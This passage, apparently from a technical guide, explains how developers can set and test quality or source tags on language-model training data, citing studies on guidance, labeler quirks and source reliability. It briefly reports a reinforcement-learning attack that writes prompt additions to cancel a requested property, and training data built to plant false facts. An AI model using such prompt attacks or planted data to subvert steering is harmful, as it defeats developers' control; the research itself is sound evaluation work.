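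Whether this removes luck depends on how the developer estimates the expected score. With the two gambles, the average winnings in the data are 0.18. The good gamble wins 0.9 on average, so its advantage is +0.72, and the bad one wins 0.1, so its advantage is −0.08. A student asked for a positive advantage then always picks the good gamble, which it wouldn't do for any requested return. But if the developer subtracts 0.18 from the result of each single play, every win gets a positive tag, and the student again chooses each gamble half the time.

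For language models, the developer would need a scorer's average score for an answer over repeated ratings, or a model that predicts this average. Neither removes the scorer's quirks, so if the scorer prefers a misconception, the wrong answer will still have a positive advantage.

### Sampling the score from the model's own prediction

A student can also predict what scores are realistic for a question, and the user can then ask for a high one among those. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used this method because one model had to play 41 Atari games with very different scores. Before each action, the procedure is:

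1. The model predicts the probability of each possible return R from what it has seen so far.
2. A program tilts these probabilities toward high returns.
3. It samples a return from the tilted distribution and writes it as the tag.
4. The model chooses an action given that tag.

The tilt multiplies each probability by an exponential factor:

p(R | expert, context) ∝ p(R | context) × exp(κ × (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

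"Lowest" and "highest" are the ends of the scale, and κ sets the strength of the tilt. With κ = 0, the model imitates typical play. Lee and colleagues used κ = 10 in every game. On a scale from 1 to 5, each extra point then multiplies a score's weight by about 12. The table applies this setting to two hypothetical questions.

| Rating | Hard question: predicted | Hard question: tilted | Easy question: predicted | Easy question: tilted |
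| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 1.7% | 5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 13.7% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 9.99% | 83.4% | 30% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 50% | 95.2% |

The program nearly always sets the score tag to 5 on the easy question and usually sets it to 4 on the hard one, where 5s are very rare.

The tilt also gives some protection against luck, because lucky results tend to be rare. Between a sure 0.9 and a 10% chance of 1, the tilt requests 0.9 about 79% of the time, so the student earns 0.73 on average instead of the 0.1 it would earn if 1 were always requested. But the tilt can't help with the two gambles, where the only high return is 1.

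Lee and colleagues' model reached 126% of human performance, although the games it learned from averaged 101%. It beat a version trained without returns in 31 of the 41 games. That version also never learned to predict returns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tilt. Nor does it show that tilting works better than a well-chosen fixed request. A smaller model also did better when trained on all the games with returns than when trained to imitate only the best 10%, which suggests that poor examples are worth keeping when they have a score.

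A simpler version, which doesn't require choosing κ, worked about as well. The model sampled 128 returns from its own prediction, and the program requested the highest. Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea in their route puzzle, where they multiplied the model's predicted returns by a preference for short routes, raised to the tenth power.

To use this method with a language model, the developer has to put the tag after the question and train the student to predict it instead of masking it. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) also studies how to choose the target automatically, because a person has to choose it in the original Decision Transformer.

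All these procedures aim for a high score, so they can't reveal whether the scorer's favorite answers are true.

### Searching on verified questions

Verified questions, whose true answers are known independently of the labelers, let the developer choose the value that produces the most right answers:

1. Keep the verified questions out of training and split them into two sets.
2. Run the student on the first set at every tag value, and without a tag.
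3. Choose the value with the most right answers, looking separately at questions where scorers or labelers are likely to share a false belief.
4. Measure the accuracy of the chosen value on the second set.

This would find the better setting in the confident-tone example, where a score of 4 beat a score of 5. It would also show when using the tag makes answers worse than using no tag.

The second set matters because the winning value may have scored highest by chance. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If five values were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would land about 2.3 points above its true accuracy on average. Testing them all on the same questions usually reduces this effect, but small differences may still be due to chance. If only 80 of the questions concern misconceptions and the student gets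 about half of them right, the standard error on those 80 is 5.6 points, so a developer who cares about misconceptions should collect more questions about them.

Trying every combination of five attributes would take 3,125 runs. Changing one attribute at a time from a sensible starting point takes 21. The developer can then repeat the process from the best setting found. This method can miss combinations that work well only together, but it avoids most combinations that never occur in the data.

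### Strengthening the tag

If the student follows a tag only loosely, a technique called classifier-free guidance can exaggerate its effect. The method comes from image generation. The model predicts the next word twice, once with the tag and once without it, and a program amplifies the difference:

guided logit = logit without tag + γ × (logit with tag − logit without tag)

A logit is the number a model gives each possible next word before converting these numbers to probabilities. The tag has no effect when γ = 0 and its ordinary effect when γ = 1. The method requires some untagged training examples, and it roughly doubles the computation because it runs the model twice.

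Suppose the student is asked whether Mercury or Venus is hotter. Without a tag, the logits are 1.0 for Mercury and 0.5 for Venus. A high-score tag raises Venus's logit to 1.5 and leaves Mercury's unchanged.

| γ | Logit for Mercury | Logit for Venus | Probability of Venus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 92% |

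For an ideal student giving one-word answers, Bayes' rule shows what the amplification does:

guided p(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x) × p(s | x, y)^γ

The scorer's verdict counts γ times, just as it counts once per round when a student repeatedly trains on its own relabeled answers. Setting γ above 1 can help when the scorer's errors are random. When labeler A supplied three quarters of the answers in the earlier example, a separate scorer that was right 75% of the time raised the probability of the right answer on a misconception question to only 0.41. With γ = 2, it reaches 0.68, so the student would again answer all 100 questions correctly. A larger γ does harm when the scorer shares A's beliefs. If A supplies half of the answers and that scorer also errs 25% of the time, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.375 without a tag to 0.17 with γ = 1 and 0.06 with γ = 2.

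Fan and colleagues tested guidance on the models they had used to compare URLs with quality scores. The models continued 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o graded the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The researchers chose γ = 1.5 after trying several values. The last two columns show the same test on a model trained without tags, which read the tag as ordinary text.

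| Subject and tag | Tagged model: no tag | Tagged model: tag | Tagged model: guidance | Untagged model: no tag | Untagged model: guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health, URL | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health, quality score of 5 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History, URL | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
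| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
| History, quality score of 5 | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

Guidance improved the tagged models in all six rows, while the ordinary tag made little difference. Fan and colleagues conclude that training with tags makes a model easier to steer. Their results clearly support this for topic and format, where guidance raised the tagged model's grade by an average of 1.4 points and the untagged model's by 0.4. For the quality score, the tagged model gained 0.8 and the untagged model 0.6, and with guidance the untagged model got the higher grade on history. For the URL, the untagged model gained slightly more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from guidance itself rather than from what the model learned about the tag, perhaps because guidance makes the model choose more likely words.

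The grades also don't measure truth alone, since correctness was only one of the four qualities graded and a language model judged it. Fan and colleagues could not use multiple-choice benchmarks that compare the probabilities of the options, because guidance distorts those probabilities. A developer who wants to test guidance on verified questions should let the student write out its answers.

Too much guidance can make a model produce nonsense. Fan and colleagues asked a model to explain why Julius Caesar was assassinated, using a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With γ = 1, the answer cited his killers' fear of losing power, then drifted to Roman clothing. With γ = 2, it gave his taste in makeup as the reason, and with γ = 4, his jewelry. A quality tag is less likely to cause such obvious errors, but a high γ could similarly exaggerate a scorer's bias toward confident answers,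 which would be harder to notice. The developer should therefore use verified questions to choose γ as well.

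## Setting a source tag at test time

Labeler names, unlike quality ratings, have no built-in order, so someone has to decide which labeler's answers the student should give.

The choice of tag is occasionally obvious. OpenChat's developers knew that GPT-4 was the better of their two sources, and their model did much worse when they switched it to GPT-3.5's tag. But a developer with fifty crowd workers usually doesn't know which of them are better.

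The decision is even harder when people disagree about what counts as a right answer. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that models every annotator in a dataset and lets the user choose a "jury" by stating which people or groups should decide and in what proportions. For comments that might be harassment, the user could ask for more women and Black jurors, who are often the targets of harassment. When practitioners tried the system, the juries they chose changed 14% of the classifications.

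Questions of fact allow a firmer test, because the developer can check which choice produces true answers. The developer can set the tag to the most accurate labeler or to whichever source makes the student most accurate, combine several sources, leave the tag out, or invent a source.

### Asking for the most accurate labeler

The natural choice is the tag of the most accurate labeler. This can also take the least compute, because a developer can estimate labelers' accuracy from how often they agree with each other, or look up their results on an entrance test, without running the student model. The method works well when labelers make the same kind of errors and differ only in how many they make.

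Choosing the tag of the more accurate labeler fails in the example with 100 questions. The misinformed labeler A is more accurate than the careless labeler B (80% against 75%), but the student gets only 80 questions right under tag A and all 100 under tag B.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed that a labeler's accuracy can matter little when the errors are random. They replaced 80% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits with random wrong digits and trained a small neural network on them. It misread 8.23% of the test images, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on the true labels. The right digit was still the most common label, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong digit. By contrast, a labeler who always swapped 4 and 9 would be right about 80% of the time, and a student that learned this habit would be no more accurate.

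Researchers who study distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, have also found that the best-performing model is often not the best teacher. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) describes a way to choose a teacher by how well its outputs suit the student. Choosing this way improved students' results by 7% on one set of math problems and 2% on another, compared with choosing the best-performing teacher.

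The best teacher can also change with the student or the stage of training. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a smaller teacher gave better results in pretraining than a much stronger one, while a stronger teacher helped in later training. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that giving the teacher more parameters or training can make the student worse. In *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026), a study of document-search models, the teacher with the lowest score produced the best student.

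These results may not have the same cause as B's advantage over A. A strong teacher may write solutions that a small student can't follow, which has nothing to do with false beliefs. But the results are a good reason to measure the student instead of the labeler, and tags make that easy. Comparing teachers this way in distillation means training a new student for each one, whereas a developer with a tagged student can try another source by changing a word in the prompt.

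### Testing the student under each tag

The developer can use verified questions to search for the best source tag, just as for the best score. This also catches problems that would not appear in any record of the labelers, such as A's beliefs affecting the student's answers under B's tag, or the student having memorised B's slips.

The main cost is the verified questions. To tell a true accuracy of 90% from one of 80%, with a separate random sample for each tag, the developer needs

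n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200 questions per tag. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that two equally good tags would appear to differ only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Testing both tags on the same questions takes fewer questions than testing each tag on a separate set. If the student's errors under the two tags are unrelated, about 200 questions in total are enough, instead of 400. If the student is right under the better tag wherever it is right under the other, and on a further 10% of questions, about 80 are enough. Most real pairs of tags probably fall between these two cases, because the same weights produce the answers under both tags.

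In the 100-question example, comparing the tags takes far fewer questions than comparing the labelers. Showing that A is a more accurate labeler than B, at 80% against 75%, would take about 1,100 questions, even if both answered the same ones. Showing that the student does better under tag B, at 100% against 80%, would take about 40. A developer who chose a tag by ranking the labelers would also choose tag A, under which the student does worse.

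Those 40 verified questions have to include enough about misconceptions. If only 5% were about misconceptions, instead of 20%, the developer would need about 160 questions. If none were, the two tags would tie no matter how many questions the developer used, because the student answers every ordinary question correctly under both. Questions that labelers disagree on are a good place to look for useful test questions.

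The developer can test all 50 tags on the same set of questions, but with so many tags, some will look good by chance. If the developer compares each tag with the untagged student and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29, and n rises to about 430. Grouping labelers who make the same errors reduces the number of comparisons.

The best tag may also depend on the topic. If it does, the developer has to test each topic separately, which takes more verified questions, and sort every new question by topic before setting the tag.

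### Voting or averaging over several tags

In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Different doctors agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who later regraded the same image repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The researchers trained one network with a separate output for each of 31 doctors, which serves the same purpose as a source tag. For each new image, they averaged the 31 predictions instead of relying on a single doctor's. In another version, they learned how much weight to give each doctor.

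Guan and colleagues compared the results with grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.83% of images, and the version with a weight for each doctor made the fewest errors. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce errors further.

They learned the weights without any verified answers. For each training image, they combined the predicted grades of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights so that the combination matched the grades from the doctors who had. This favors doctors who are accurate and doctors whose errors differ from everyone else's. But it treats the other doctors' opinions as the truth, so if most doctors shared a mistake, it would give more weight to those who made it.

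With only labelers A and B, an equal average gives the same result as no tag. If the developer gives B more than two thirds of the weight, the student gets all 100 questions right, but the developer has to know that B should get that much weight.

A vote can beat an average when labelers make many random errors. Suppose one labeler always gets a question wrong because of a misconception, and two careless labelers each get it right 60% of the time. The average probability of the right answer is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4, so the wrong answer is more likely. In a vote, the student gives its most likely answer under each tag. The right answer wins two to one because it is the most likely answer under both careless labelers' tags.

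Voting doesn't correct a false belief that most of the sources share. If labeler D, who has all of A's beliefs, joins A and B, the wrong answer wins two to one on every misconception. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) warns of a similar problem when language models label text. When a model labeled the same text under ten differently worded prompts, taking the majority answer made its labels much more consistent, with a score of 0.95. But if the model has a systematic bias, voting can make the wrong label more consistent too. A developer who can identify like-minded labelers could reduce the problem by giving each group a single vote.

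Voting also requires running the student separately with each tag, and a program must be able to check whether two answers match. For essays and other free-form text, a program could instead average the student's next-word probabilities across the tags.

### Leaving the tag out

Omitting the tag avoids having to choose a source, but this works only if the student saw some untagged examples in training. An ideal student then blends the sources in proportion to how much each one wrote.

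The blend can work very well when the experts are specialists. Zhang and colleagues analyse a case in which each expert is always right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere. If the student gives the most likely answer, the guesses cancel out, leaving the specialist's correct answer in every area, so the student beats all the experts. In their chess experiments, most of the improvement from answering at low temperature came from a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably well and then lose through one blunder that other players would not have made.

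The errors of specialists who hold false beliefs outside their own areas would not cancel out as well. The blend also gives the most weight to whoever wrote the most answers, which hurts the student in the 100-question example unless B wrote well over half of them. The developer should still always measure the untagged student, because a tag is worth setting only if the student does better with it.

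### Inventing a source

A user can also write a tag that never appeared in training. An unused code such as "labeler 51" carries no information about how to answer, so its effect is hard to predict. The effect of a meaningful name may be easier to predict, because the student may have learned what the name's parts usually indicate.

Gao and colleagues tried both real and invented website names with their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model. The names still affected its output, even though the last stage of its training had left them out. In one test, the researchers put a real name before each question and gave no solved examples.

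| Website name before the question | Easy science (%) | Hard science (%) | Common sense (%) | Science facts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

4chan is a message board known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster is a trivia site. The paper's introduction credits the gain of about 6 points on common sense to factquizmaster.com, an invented address, but the detailed results show that it came from Fact Monster.

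The invented names helped less. Gao and colleagues made up website names to suit their ten benchmarks, without trying alternatives, and this time gave the model five solved examples before each question. With these names, the model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The score of a model trained without website names barely changed, from 55.7% to 55.8%.

An invented name can work because the model has learned what kinds of text tend to follow words such as "fact" and "quiz" in an address, and a new name can combine those words. Fan and colleagues note that a website's name usually reflects the format and quality of its pages. A quiz site contains short questions and the expected answers, much like a benchmark. (A developer who replaced the names with random strings would keep MeCo's benefit in training but lose this option.)

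This is weak evidence that the model has become more truthful. The same model scored 63.8% on common sense with five solved examples and no website name, which is higher than its score with the trivia site's name and no examples. The name may therefore have helped mainly by indicating that the text was a quiz, and solved examples indicate this better.

The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common false beliefs, are no more convincing. The invented name www.factcheckfun.com raised MeCo's score from 38.5% to 40.1%. But it also raised the score of the model trained without website names, from 35.2% to 37.1%, so the gain doesn't seem to come from training with tags. An invented source also has no answers for the developer to check. The student can only generalize from its training data to a site with such a name, and real quizzes sometimes repeat misconceptions.

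Real names with good reputations can mislead in the same way. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts, with or without en.wikipedia.org at the start, and scored them with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. MeCo's toxicity score with the name was several times lower than an ordinary model's score without it. Adding the name also lowered the ordinary model's score, but by less. Wikipedia contains few insults, so a model can lower its toxicity by copying Wikipedia's tone without making its statements more accurate.

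Fan and colleagues give examples in which changing the URL changed the tone of a model's output, but reputable URLs didn't prevent false claims. They had a model trained with URLs continue the phrase "Paris is known for". With the URL of a medical news site, the continuation described the city as the place where insulin and the X-ray were discovered, though neither was discovered there. With the *New York Times* URL, it listed short facts, including the false claim that Paris is the largest city in Europe. With Reddit's URL, it turned to nightlife and cinema. The model was small, however, and had little knowledge to draw on.

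The wording of a tag can also be a poor guide to its effect. Castillo and colleagues wanted users to steer their model with a one-sentence description, so they looked for features whose written descriptions resembled the sentence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting settings had a similarity of only 0.03 to settings derived from examples of the desired text. A learned correction raised this to 0.41. A user who writes "careful astronomer" as a tag should likewise test its effect before relying on it.

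### When the prompt competes with the tag

The surrounding text can weaken the effect of any tag in the prompt. An untagged model infers the source from the text so far, as Castillo and colleagues point out, so whoever writes the text controls how much weight each source gets. Suppose an untagged model starts with a probability of 90% that the source is careful and 10% that it is careless, and the careless source is four times as likely as the careful one to write each careless sentence. Three such sentences change the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of the careful source to 64 to 9 against it, which lowers its probability to 12%. If the careful source is right 95% of the time and the careless one 55%, the chance of a right answer falls from 91% to 60%.

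For an ideal student, the tag determines the source whatever the rest of the text suggests, but a real student may behave differently. Every tag in training matched the text that followed, so the student never trained on a prompt with B's tag and A's style. Solved examples in the prompt can create this conflict, because five answers typical of A are evidence for A even when B's tag is at the top. A user might also type a second tag into the question, by accident or on purpose.

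The developer can take some precautions:

- Write the tags with special tokens and remove these tokens from anything the user types.
- Repeat the tag in every turn of a conversation, as OpenChat does.
- Put answers from several labelers into some training prompts, each with its own tag, so that the student learns to follow the nearest tag instead of the surrounding text.

Castillo and colleagues did something related to the last of these by splicing their training text so that earlier words predicted later ones less well. This made the tags more useful to the model.

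Their separate channel for tags also resisted another attack in most cases. For this attack, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt additions that would cancel a requested property. The attack succeeded on 2 of 37 properties with the separate channel, compared with 11 of 33 for a similar-sized model with SteerLM-style tags in its prompt. The channel gave no special protection against attacks that directly changed the model's internal activations. Their model also scored lower than the comparison model on most general benchmarks, which they attribute to reusing the same training text almost ten times.

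When the user sets no tag, Castillo and colleagues' model predicts one from its own text, so the text can again influence the tag. Even if the user sets one, a separate channel only keeps the text from overriding that choice. If the user chooses a labeler with false beliefs, the channel will make those beliefs harder to dislodge.

### Which kind of tag is easier to set

In Fan and colleagues' comparison, choosing a URL by hand for each benchmark helped barely more than using the same top quality score for all of them.

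| | Score tag | Source tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible first choice | A high value that is common in the data | None, unless someone already knows a reliable source |
| Settings to compare | A few for a single rating, thousands for several attributes | One for each labeler or group |
| When the topic changes | The same value often still works, but may be too high for hard questions | Another labeler may be better |
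| When a new labeler joins | The scorer rates the new answers on the existing scale | The student has to learn a new tag |

Without verified questions, a single score is easier to set than a source tag, because a user who knows nothing about the labelers can still choose a reasonable one. To choose a source tag, the user would have to rely on the labelers' reputations or on estimates of their accuracy, which favor A over B in the example.

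Most of this advantage disappears if the developer has verified questions, because a program can try five ratings or fifty names on the same questions. Trying more settings does take more computing time and require a stricter test. The developer may then find that no setting of the score tag works well, as in the 100-question example when the scorer shares A's beliefs.

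## Checking whether the student learned the truth or the labeler

Even with the best tag, a student usually gets some verified questions wrong, and its accuracy alone doesn't show why. If it answers 80% correctly, the other 20% may come from random gaps in its knowledge or from a labeler's false beliefs. Voting over several tags can remove random errors, but correcting a false belief requires a different source or scorer.

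This check needs answers that don't come from the labelers. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong, because the researchers had put the same systematic errors into the training and validation data. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026), a study of models that estimate where people are looking, recommends measuring error on annotated data, however small the sample, because a student can match its teacher closely and still be poor at the task. In that study, comparing the labels themselves with the annotations was a good shortcut, ranking the students trained on ten sources of labels almost correctly (rank correlation of about 0.9). The shortcut would fail in the example with 100 questions, where labeler A is more accurate but produces the worse student.

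### Questions that separate the quirk from the truth

The developer can test for a known quirk in five steps:

1. Compare a labeler's answers with verified ones, and write down the labeler's quirk as a rule.
2. Collect verified questions on which the rule gives a wrong answer, and similar questions on which it gives the right one. Keep both sets out of training.
3. Run the student on both sets under every tag and without a tag. Run the original model, from before fine-tuning, on them too.
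4. For each run, record the accuracy on both sets and the share of errors that match the rule's answer.
5. Repeat the test on a topic that the labeler never covered.

A question can show whether the student learned the truth or the labeler only if the two would give different answers. For example, Mallen and colleagues gave "Bob", the unreliable name in their experiment, several quirks, one of which is to say that a city is in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Asking about Tokyo doesn't help, because the correct answer and Bob's answer are both yes. Asking about New York or Sydney does, because Bob wrongly says no for New York and yes for Sydney.

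On yes-or-no questions, a student that gets New York wrong has necessarily given Bob's answer. The share of errors that match the rule is then always 100%, so the developer has to compare the accuracy on the two sets instead. With four options, a student that errs at random picks the rule's answer in only a third of its errors. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the original model's errors are a better baseline than chance.

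The test also needs enough errors. Khan and Misri had a second model label their test questions, and it disagreed with the reference labels on 33 multiple-choice questions. On 18 of these (55%), it chose the wrong option they had predicted from common confusions, compared with 27% for a random choice. The margin of error around the 55% runs from 38% to 70%, which makes pure chance unlikely but is too wide to show how systematic the disagreements were.

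Finding the rule can be the hardest step. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a statistical method for separating an annotator's consistent tendencies from the effects of ambiguous questions and of one person's changing answers. Only a consistent tendency gives the developer a rule to test, and the developer still has to work out what that rule is.

### What imitation looks like in the numbers

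The table shows four hypothetical students answering four-option questions. Every student except the second slips on 4% of questions, and every slip is equally likely to result in any of the other three options.

| Student | Accuracy where the quirk is right | Accuracy where the quirk is wrong | Errors in the previous column that match the quirk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has learned the truth | 96% | 96% | 33% |
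| Makes many random errors | 70% | 70% | 33% |
| Imitates the labeler | 96% | 1% | 97% |
| Imitates the labeler on half of the questions | 96% | 49% | 95% |

The imitator scores as well as the truthful student on ordinary questions. If only 5% of the test questions involved the quirk, it would score 91% overall, compared with the truthful student's 96%, and the developer might never investigate further.

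*DATE-LM* (2025) shows why it helps to count right answers and quirk-matching errors separately. It trained models on a mixture of true facts and deliberately false ones. Models with 1 billion parameters gave more of the true answers and more of the planted false ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably learned most of the true facts in earlier training, became no more accurate but gave many more of the planted false answers. Someone who looked only for a gain in accuracy would have concluded that the training had no effect on Llama.

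Comparing tags in the same way shows how well the student keeps its sources apart. Suppose the quirk is labeler A's. The student should give the quirk's answers often under tag A, but no more often under tag B than the original model does. If it gives them more often under tag B too, it has carried A's beliefs over to that tag. If it gives them equally often under both tags, it is ignoring the tag.

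### A topic the labeler never covered

On a topic the labeler covered, the student may only be recalling individual answers, so a new topic is a better test of whether it has learned something more general. Suppose a labeler believes that being nearer the Sun always makes a place hotter, and has only answered questions about planets. The developer can ask the student, under that labeler's tag, why summer is warmer than winter. The right answer is the tilt of the Earth's axis, while the labeler's belief suggests that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer.

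If the student gives the second answer more often with the tag than without it, it has learned a belief that it applies to new questions. If the tag makes no difference, the student is relying on its earlier training or on what other labelers said about the seasons. For a reliable labeler, the developer hopes the tag makes answers on the new topic more accurate, which would mean the student has learned that the source is reliable as well as what the source said.

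### The same test for a score tag

With score tags, the developer looks for the scorer's quirks. The developer can find them by giving the scorer pairs of right and wrong answers that are similar in length and tone, and noting where it rates the wrong one higher. The developer then runs the student with each score tag and records its accuracy, the length of its answers, and how often it states an answer without words such as "probably". Accuracy has to be measured against verified answers, because the scorer would mark answers that fit its quirks as correct.

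The table shows the results of this test on the 100 questions that A and B answered. It gives the average chance of a right answer, first when the user asks for a low score and then when the user asks for a high one. The first scorer judges answers by the truth and the second by A's beliefs. Each misjudges a random 25% of answers by its own standard.

| Scorer | 80 ordinary questions | 20 misconceptions | All 100 questions |
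| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges by the truth | 70% → 95% | 17% → 64% | 59% → 89% |
| Judges by A's beliefs | 70% → 95% | 64% → 17% | 69% → 80% |
| Rewards only length | 88% → 88% | 38% → 38% | 78% → 78% |

With the second scorer, requesting a higher score raises overall accuracy by 11 points but makes answers about the misconceptions much worse. With the third, the answers only get longer. If accuracy and length rise together, the developer can check whether accuracy still rises among answers of similar length. The developer should also check that, among answers the student states without reservation, the share that are right does not fall as the requested score rises.

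### A truthful name and an untruthful one

Mallen and colleagues trained models on Alice's right answers and Bob's wrong ones, which tests source tags in a setting where the truth is known. How much the results differed between the two names depended heavily on Bob's rule. The table shows how well true statements ranked above false ones on the hardest quarter of the questions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The rankings come from classifiers trained to predict Alice's or Bob's answers from the models' last layer. These classifiers gave similar results to the models' own output.

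| Question | Bob's rule for saying yes | With Bob's name | With Alice's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this the square of the number? | The first digit is one too high | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | It lies east of Greenwich | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's largest city | 0.89 | 0.93 |
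| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the last two questions, the name made little or no difference. Mallen and colleagues say this is because the models had trouble learning these errors. The gap on capitals was probably also small because the largest city is often the capital, so Bob is often right. In some tests, they scored only the statements on which Alice and Bob disagree, which avoids this problem.

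The models represented two sets of beliefs at the same time, and the name determined which set they answered from. They represented the right answers even under Bob's name, and classifiers trained on Bob's answers still tracked his beliefs under Alice's name. A tag can thus keep a quirk out of the student's answers without removing it from the student.

A developer may be able to verify answers only to easy questions. Classifiers trained on Alice's easy questions still recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts on Bob's hard ones. The researchers also built a detector that flagged activations unlike those the models normally produce on Alice's easy questions. Without any examples of Bob's errors, it distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average score of about 0.94 on the same scale. Such a detector might help a developer notice a quirk nobody has described,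 but it needs a starting set of questions on which the student is known to be truthful.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiments with recurrent networks, a different kind of language model. In both studies the researchers decided which name was truthful, so the experiments don't show whether a student can identify the truthful source by itself.

### Learning which source to believe

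Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with invented chatbots and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 chatbots. The two sources described each chatbot differently. TechNews might say that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews says that it gives the opposite of an adjective.

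For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched either TechNews's claim or BusinessNews's. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its claim. For the other 20 chatbots, the model saw only the two conflicting claims. At test time, the researchers asked the model what those 20 chatbots do and counted how often it gave TechNews's version.

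| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews | Standard deviation over five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

When TechNews was 75% reliable, the model followed it 92% of the time. The model had evidently learned to prefer the more reliable source rather than follow each source in proportion to its reliability. At 50%, the two sources were equally reliable, and the model's slight preference for TechNews may come from the name, since the claims were about technology.

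The user set no tag in this test. The model learned from the untagged descriptions which source to believe, and applied that to chatbots that had no untagged descriptions. A developer might get a similar effect by adding some verified, untagged answers to the training data, in addition to the verified questions kept for testing. But the model would learn only which source agrees with the untagged text. If that text came from labelers who share a misconception, the model would learn to prefer whichever source repeats it.

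In Berglund and colleagues' test, the model only had to recall a description. When it also had to act as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive. Acting on a description was much harder than recalling it, even without conflicting sources. In another experiment, GPT-3 performed the described task at most 6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and 17% of the time after the researchers rephrased each description in 300 ways. A student might therefore recall which labeler is right about the planets and still not use that knowledge in a longer answer.

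### Random strings as tags

A tag like "TechNews" already means something to a language model. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage by using random six-character strings as tags. They took 4,000 famous people, gave most of them a random alias such as "xyz", and wrote six questions about each person. Each definition had a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

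They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained definitions and questions. When a definition with a reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the training answers described xyz as a queen. When a definition with an unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers contradicted it, for example by placing abc in the United Kingdom. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, so only the tag indicated whether to believe them.

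| Tag | Definitions in the first stage | Definitions in the second stage | Rank when asked directly for the name behind a new alias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Agree with the training answers | New aliases | Second |
| Unreliable | Contradict the training answers | New aliases | Third |
| Never seen before | None | New aliases | First |

After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag than about those whose definitions had carried the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot this gap without giving a number, and describe it as small but significant over 20 runs. The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. Training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the difference.

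The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 7B also showed it, and a much smaller model trained from scratch on a number task showed it weakly. The researchers believe size matters partly because their test relies on knowledge such as where Socrates lived. The student's knowledge would similarly help it recognize a bad labeler in ordinary data.

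When the researchers asked for the name directly, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the tag that had proven reliable. They say they are unsure why. When they trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag. A developer who adds a new labeler's answers later therefore can't assume that the student will rely on them less until the labeler has a track record.

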